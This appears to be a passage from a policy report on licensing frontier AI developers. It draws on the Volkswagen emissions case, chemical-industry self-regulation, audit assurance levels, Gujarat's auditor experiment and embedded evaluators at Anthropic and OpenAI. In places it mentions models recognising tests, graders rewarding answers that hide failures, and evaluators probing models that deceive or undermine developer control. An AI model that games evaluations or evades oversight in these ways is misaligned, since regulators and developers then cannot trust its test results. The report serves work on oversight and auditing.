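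A visible requirement separates careful companies from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more to meet. A rule that every applicant must file a 60-page safety framework fails this test, because a careless company's lawyers can write one as cheaply as a careful company's, and perhaps more cheaply if they don't have to consult the engineers. If the authority instead hired skilled attackers to spend eight weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of each company's model, a careful company whose safeguards already worked would lose little more than the eight weeks. A careless company would have to build proper safeguards or expect to fail.

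Making a licence requirement more expensive for everyone doesn't help prevent imitation. The right to sell a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, so a company that wants to avoid the safety work would gladly pay for a 600-page framework instead. The authority needs conditions that applicants can meet most cheaply by doing the safety work.

### A vendor that stops at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled this incentive mathematically. They call the outcome proxy compliance, meaning that the visible requirement is met but less is done to reduce harm than would be best for society. The model has two players, a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer, such as a hospital, that buys it. The regulator makes no choices in the model. Its penalties and inspection powers are fixed in advance, and both players know them.

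The vendor moves first and chooses two quantities. Auditability, *t*, is how easy the vendor makes it for others to check the system, for example by supplying records and access for testing. Mitigation, *e*, is how much the vendor does to prevent harm. Each increase in either quantity costs more than the one before, and going from halfway to the maximum costs three times as much as going from zero to halfway.

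The deployer buys the system if its auditability meets a required minimum. It then chooses a level of monitoring, *m*, which also costs money. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the probability of harm if the vendor does nothing.

The regulator can penalise a vendor only if there is evidence. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of evidence is 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*), which rises with both auditability (*t*) and monitoring (*m*). If auditability is 0.2 and there is no monitoring, the chance is 18 percent. Independent audits add an amount Δ to the vendor's exposure, however little the vendor cooperates.

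The vendor does best by setting auditability exactly at the floor, because going higher would cost money, win no extra customers and make it easier to prove that the system had done harm. It reduces the risk only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. If evidence of harm emerges only a fifth of the time, the vendor takes roughly a fifth of the harm into account, while society bears all of it.

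Burnat and Davidson add a refinement, which is that a vendor can expect its customer to monitor less if there is less harm to find. Less monitoring means less evidence, so the vendor gets a small extra benefit from mitigation. When the penalty and the cost constant both equal 1, the vendor's mitigation, up to the maximum of θ, is

*e* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ.

Customers monitor less closely when it is harder for them to leave. A hospital that has built its procedures around one system can't credibly threaten to switch or demand compensation, so it gains less from finding faults and looks for them less carefully. Burnat and Davidson represent this with a switching cost.

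In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the floor is 0.2 and all other constants are 1. The best mitigation for society is then 0.6, which removes the harm completely.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

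The vendor's auditability is 0.2 in every row, so the three cases would look identical to a regulator that checked only the visible requirement. Easier switching reduces expected harm by about 27 percent. When the regulator adds strong audits, the harm disappears and the customer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

The audits matter more here than the easier switching. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough for full mitigation in this example, however locked in the customer was. They also find that compulsory incident reports and liability for the harm itself would increase mitigation, because both depend less on evidence that the vendor controls.

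### When the floor is a licence condition

In the worked example, the floor could be a customer's purchasing rule. A vendor that misses it loses only that customer, but failing a licence condition would lose it the whole market. Nearly every vendor would therefore meet the licence condition, but would still have no reason to do more than it requires.

The floor can still help, because raising it makes harm easier to prove and the vendor responds with more mitigation. If the floor in the high lock-in case rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the same equations give mitigation of about 0.41 instead of 0.23, and expected harm falls from 0.37 to 0.19. But this works only if the requirement helps somebody find evidence. If the authority asks for more documentation that doesn't help detect harm, the vendor's costs go up and its mitigation stays the same.

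A licence also allows a larger penalty, because the authority can take away the right to operate. In the high lock-in case, a penalty about 3.3 times as large (0.6 ÷ 0.18) would produce full mitigation without any independent audits. The authority might also be able to make mitigation itself a condition of the licence, an option that Burnat and Davidson do not give their regulator. The eight-week attack on each company's safeguards would be such a condition, because it measures something close to the result the public wants.

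The model has only one vendor, so there is no Company A for B to undercut. The game is played once, so the vendor can't earn a reputation, and there are no outside attackers. Everyone also knows how dangerous the system is. Burnat and Davidson leave to later work the case in which vendors know their own risks and use visible choices to signal them. A licensing authority most needs to understand that case, since careful and careless vendors might end up looking different or exactly alike.

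Some of the assumptions are also bleak. The vendor cares about harm only because of the penalty, though some real companies would do more than the law rewards. The customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but still bases the purchase only on auditability, which seems odd. Burnat and Davidson describe the numbers as illustrative and warn that audits can themselves become a ceremony that adds little to detection.

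### An illustration of what deters imitation

Suppose that Company B still saves $100 million by imitating A, and that outsiders detect the imitation half the time. These figures are invented, but they show how large a penalty has to be. A company that cares only about money will imitate unless

chance of detection × chance that the regulator then acts × cost of the penalty > saving from imitation.

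| Penalty | Chance of detection | Chance the regulator acts | Expected cost to B | Does it deter B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | 50% | 100% | $0.5 million | No |
| Suspension costing $400 million | 50% | 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| The same suspension | 50% | 10% | $20 million | No |
| Narrower suspension costing $250 million | 50% | 90% | $112.5 million | Yes |

The $400 million suspension deters B only if the regulator would impose it in more than half of the cases it detects. Regulators are more likely to impose a narrower suspension, so it could deter B better even though it costs B less.

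B may also have to do the skipped work once someone catches it. Imitation would then save it only $50 million on average (0.5 × $100 million), but neither the $1 million fine nor the rarely used suspension would deter it.

Most fines in current American law are closer to the top row of the table. At California's maximum of $1 million, imitation would stay profitable for B unless it expected fines for more than 200 separate violations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's maximum of $3 million for later violations would lower the number of violations needed to about 67. The daily fine of $1 million in the proposed FRONTIER Act would deter B only if the violation lasted more than 200 days and the government fined B for each day.

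The European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent. It would deter B if B's turnover were above about $6.7 billion, since half of 3 percent of that is $100 million. A company with turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of $900 million, or an expected cost of $450 million. But if the Commission imposed the maximum in only one detected case in ten, the expected cost would fall to $45 million.

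All these calculations assume that imitation breaks a rule, but it may not if the written conditions are weak. On the other hand, fines are only part of what a company risks. B could also lose customers and staff or face lawsuits, and its managers may fear public disgrace more than a loss that shareholders would bear.

### Volkswagen and the fixed test

Even an enormous penalty won't deter people who don't expect to be caught. In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate, similar to a deployment licence, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. The carmaker has to show that the car stays within emission limits in a standard laboratory test, whose speeds and timings it knows in advance.

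Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls at full strength during tests and reduced them on the road, where some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen gave the authorities technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

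The certificate was therefore the company's reason to cheat and also a large part of how the authorities got it to confess. The weakness was that the company could predict every detail of the test. An AI developer that knew the regulator's questions in advance could similarly train its model to answer them well. The developer might not even need to intend any deception, since some models already recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

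### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Imitation is even easier if there is no penalty for breaking a standard. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In US polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

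The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that they specified activities rather than results. A company that had to reduce its waste could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outside verification was required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

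King and Lenox studied which companies joined and whether they became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen", an explanation that fits Company B rather well. If every firm displays the same commitment, neighbours and campaigners find it harder to pick out the worst polluters, which benefit most from going unnoticed. After an accident, a member could also point to the programme as evidence that it had followed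 accepted practice.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is inconclusive. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This comparison depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster than other firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

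A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to account for firms choosing whether to join. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase is equal to roughly four years of that decline.

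The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If the accident and pollution results are both roughly right, members took real precautions against accidents while letting pollution rise. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI developers might similarly work hard to prevent theft of their models but do less about dangers that mostly threaten outsiders.

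Defenders of Responsible Care said it had changed since the years King and Lenox studied. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes one as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a compulsory security programme with outside verification was in place. In 2005 the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants. But *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found no statistically significant effect of this change on accidents, and it did not measure pollution. Certification may have had less to improve if membership had already prevented many accidents.

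Chemical companies could legally operate without joining Responsible Care, so it was not a licence. King and Lenox contrast it with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. The body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. This gives some support to licensing, provided the authority is willing to use its power.

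### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. The arrangement had no penalties and no system for monitoring compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point for each question if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two people separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

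The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, because they had joined a government consortium. But only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and only two could show that they gave the government information they hadn't published. Just two could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

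Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their model weights. The average was either 17 or 23 percent, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no points in their text and full marks in their table. A low score doesn't show that the weights were unprotected, because a company with good security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves.

The study measured what companies disclosed, which could be better or worse than what they did. Some of the scoring was generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, including several that made no such products. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed the companies' behaviour, since they might have done the same things anyway. Burnat and Davidson consider the results consistent with proxy compliance, but vague promises and ordinary secrecy could have produced a similar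 pattern.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. In the chemical industry, the dirtier firms tended to join, but the two findings do not necessarily conflict, because King and Lenox measured pollution while Wang and colleagues measured documents. The Forum publishes guidance meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members could have become better at safety, better at describing it, or both.

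### Scoring the safety frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They asked, for example, whether a framework stated how much risk the company would accept and who could stop a release. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider".

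Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI's scored 33 percent and Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining an acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could check. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that AI risk management is young. They scored only the frameworks, so a company could score badly despite strong unpublished practices, or score well with a well-written framework it ignored. They also checked only whether a framework described a process, without judging the quality of the process. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

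Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers could learn from them, but also that a company may find it easier to publish an ambitious document when it is under less pressure to carry it out. Two of the leading developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both new versions were weaker in places. In several passages, xAI replaced "would" with "may".

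The scores do not cover the framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on their wider safety practices. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that these grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

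The Future of Life Institute also noticed that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks still "have weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts roughly this result, in which documents get longer without adding these more demanding commitments, though the new laws may not have had time to change what companies do.

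Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, three times the median. As they argue, this is evidence that companies could readily make stronger commitments. But if a licence depended on the score, a company could get most of the way to 54 percent by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing how it builds or tests its models.

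## How outsiders can check what a company does

If Company B copied the best passages from its rivals' safety frameworks, nobody could tell from the text whether its staff followed them. To find out, an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or examines a company's practices) would have to look at the model, the records of how B built it, or how B's managers decided to release it.

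### What each kind of access can reveal

Public documents are the easiest place to start, because anyone can read them without B's permission. Suppose B promises in its framework to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, then claims in its system card that it followed the framework but lists no such test. A careful reader would notice the missing test, but would miss B's false suggestion that it had tested thoroughly for weapons knowledge, because the system card wouldn't say that the test took one afternoon.

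The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) also saw unpublished material. It found that Anthropic's summary of a survey on how its staff used the model had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator that checked only the conclusion would have missed the weak reasoning, which could matter more with the next model.

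An evaluator can also query the model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access. Better arrangements let the evaluator try several versions of the model, switch off its safety filters and read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Querying could expose a false claim that B's model cannot give a beginner usable help with a weapon, since a single usable answer would disprove it. It would miss a false claim that B uses no stronger model internally, because the evaluator can query only the models B provides. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does the kind of work the paper recommends,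 but it is plainly right about the timing.

Outsiders can run other checks if they have access to a model's internals and training records, which is called white-box access when it is complete. If B claims that it never rewarded its model for deceiving people, they could check the training logs, which might show that B's automatic grader gave high marks to answers that hid a failure. Computing records could expose a secret training run. If B's chips performed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months and its known projects account for only 2 × 10²⁶, B has to explain the rest. But these records would not disprove a false claim that B's head of safety can stop a launch.

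For that, the evaluator needs interviews and decision logs. A log might show that the head of safety objected to the last three launches and that all three went ahead on time. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management, but warns that they may also censor themselves. Even candid interviews would miss a false claim that everyone at B believes, such as that the model cannot recognise when it is being tested.

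An evaluator can be right about everything it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The company might offer its public chatbot for inspection while its engineers use a riskier version. It might relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the evaluator leaves. It might protect its customers' accounts well but store its model weights carelessly.

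### Four levels of assurance

The statement "an auditor has examined this company" could therefore describe very different audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
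| 1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a model; a few unpublished documents | Most of what the company says | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Partial access to the insides of key models; samples of training logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | $1 million or more |
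| 3 (high) | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

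A level 1 auditor might discover a dangerous ability in B's model if standard tests can reveal it, but would largely rely on B's own account of its testing. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and compare its decision records with its stated policies. This should expose B's one-afternoon test, but probably wouldn't expose a determined fraud, such as a hidden model or forged records.

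Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become practical in early to mid-2026. They called their cost estimates very uncertain, but even a $5 million level 2 audit would cost far less than the $100 million B saved by imitating A in the earlier example.

In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Much of the difficulty is in proving that something, such as a secret training run, doesn't exist. Auditors would have to account for all of a company's significant computing, which is technically hard, and would need cryptographic proof that nobody had altered the records. Level 4 would also require trustworthy checks on the chips, including taking some apart to look for tampering. There was software that let an auditor test a model while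 both sides kept their secrets, but developers and testers had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

There were also organisational obstacles. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors who work with a company for years and are paid by someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments required audits. This interest doesn't make the levels less useful, because auditors at every level must disclose what they did not check.

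If a company refuses to show an auditor something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. That rule would suit a licence well, because the company could not then benefit from providing little evidence.

### Reviewing whether a company follows its framework

A regulator may want a narrower examination that covers only compliance with the company's safety framework. Homewood and colleagues wrote mainly about reviews that companies commission voluntarily, but a regulator would also face the choices they describe.

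The reviewer could be a large accounting firm, a specialist evaluator such as METR, a law firm, a security auditor, or some combination. Accountants know how to check whether an organisation follows its procedures, but may not recognise a poor test for biological weapons risk. The reviewer also needs to turn the framework into things it can check. A commitment like "We protect our model weights" is too vague to pass or fail, so the reviewer could break it down into specific controls, such as requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, and check each one. Or it could grade how mature each of the company's processes is.

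In a minimalist review, an accounting firm reads organisation charts and public documents and compares them with the written framework. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the result. This would suit Company B, which could truthfully advertise an independent review by a famous firm without giving the reviewers access to its engineers.

In the most thorough version, the accountants work with technical experts, examine internal systems and check a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The review is annual, which seems too infrequent for companies that release several models a year. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring between reviews.

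Homewood and colleagues also take seriously companies' worries that reviewers cost money, take up staff time and may leak secrets. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open, or by making them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers can still find out under these precautions that, for example, a test took one afternoon, so fear of leaks is a poor reason to refuse a review altogether.

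### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Deep access is of little use if the auditor doesn't want to report what it finds. The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

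Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state approved the auditors and limited how many years in a row one could work for the same factory, but an auditor who reported high pollution could still expect to lose the client.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The economists randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'.

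Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives had corrupted the reports, not the auditors' skills or characters.

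Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The new system changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

It is less clear how well this would work for AI. Central payment should carry over most easily, because a fund can pay AI auditors just as it pays environmental ones. Random assignment is harder with only a handful of developers. If three organisations are competent to test for biological weapons, B knows one of them will come and can spend the year before the audit building relationships with all three. The auditors will also know they are likely to assess B again. A regulator that oversees hundreds of factories can notice that one auditor's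 readings are always just under the limit, but one that sees only three AI audits a year could learn much less.

A model's danger is much harder to measure than a chimney's smoke, so a difference between two evaluators' results would not show that either had lied. Repeat measurements are better suited to questions of fact. A second team could repeat some of an evaluator's tests, or check how many hours the evaluator's staff had spent on them.

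The factories also had to admit their auditors, because the law required the audit. AI companies have mostly admitted evaluators voluntarily, so an evaluator can depend on a company even if it takes no fee. METR, for instance, is funded by donations but relies on the companies it studies for access to their models. Gujarat's factories also cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them. More truthful reports about B would change little if nobody had the power to act on them.

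### Who accredits, chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own auditors and assessors, as in Gujarat's old system. The government would license adequacy assessors, so it could at least exclude incompetent ones. Trahan's updated version of the bill could change these terms.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

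Suppose a thorough audit costs an auditor $1 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. The superficial auditor can charge $400,000, twice its costs, and promise not to delay the launch. Company B will hire it. Company A might prefer the thorough auditor, but its managers will have to explain why they paid more than twice as much for a report with the same legal effect. After a few years, the thorough auditor may have to make its audits less thorough or find other work.

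Bullock thought this competition was inevitable, but it may not be. An insurer or a hospital that relied on the report could insist on a strict auditor, and some auditors would care about their reputations. But Gujarat's auditors had the state's approval and still filed false reports, so licensing auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would do for some, is unlikely to be enough. Hashim reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

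ARI's three-phase plan would come closest to Gujarat's new system. ARI believes there is no healthy market for private evaluators yet, so the government would at first do all the examinations itself. Private evaluators would enter one area of risk at a time, after an official had certified that enough competent ones existed. They would check only compliance with frameworks.

| Proposal | Who accredits private evaluators | Who chooses them | Who pays |
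|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The government, for adequacy assessors | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves | The developer, by implication | The developer, by implication |
| ARI, phase one | Not needed; the government examines | Not needed | The government |
| ARI, phase two | The government | The developer, with the government examining too | The developer, through a fund that the regulator runs |
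| ARI, phase three | The government | The developer picks one and the government assigns another | The developer, through the same fund |

In phase three, B could still pick the most lenient accredited evaluator for its first examination. But if the evaluator the government assigned found serious problems that B's evaluator had missed, the regulator would investigate why, and an evaluator that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself in every area, so its staff stayed competent enough to check the private evaluators' work.

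ARI would also rotate evaluators, restrict moves between evaluators and developers, and cap the share of an evaluator's income that could come from any one developer. It wants the cap to depend on the size of the market. An evaluator that divided its work equally among five developers would get 20 percent of its income from each, so a 10 percent cap would force it to find half its income elsewhere. Evaluators could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was duplicating their work, but would lose it once public safety depended on them.

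### METR inside Anthropic

Some developers have started letting evaluators, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such a team continuing access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and office space.

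Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. With a joint investment of that size, Accenture looks more like a business partner than METR does.

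METR's first big report after the announcement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The time and access come close to assurance level 2, though METR investigated one question rather than auditing the whole company.

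METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

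METR's right to disclose the redactions at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR's access to the unredacted report also exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unredacted report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with the private version could have noticed how much doubt it left out.

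A licensing authority would not have to accept the redactions a company makes for the public. The company could give the authority the full report and publish a shorter one, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation has a defined task, and the access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

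Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if one turns out to be the most deceptive. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including those results.

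*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that monitoring had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as a log, before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

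METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI's terms also allow delays before the assessors publish.

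OpenAI had no legal duty to invite in the four assessors in its new safety programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report may well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

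### The comparison with bank examiners

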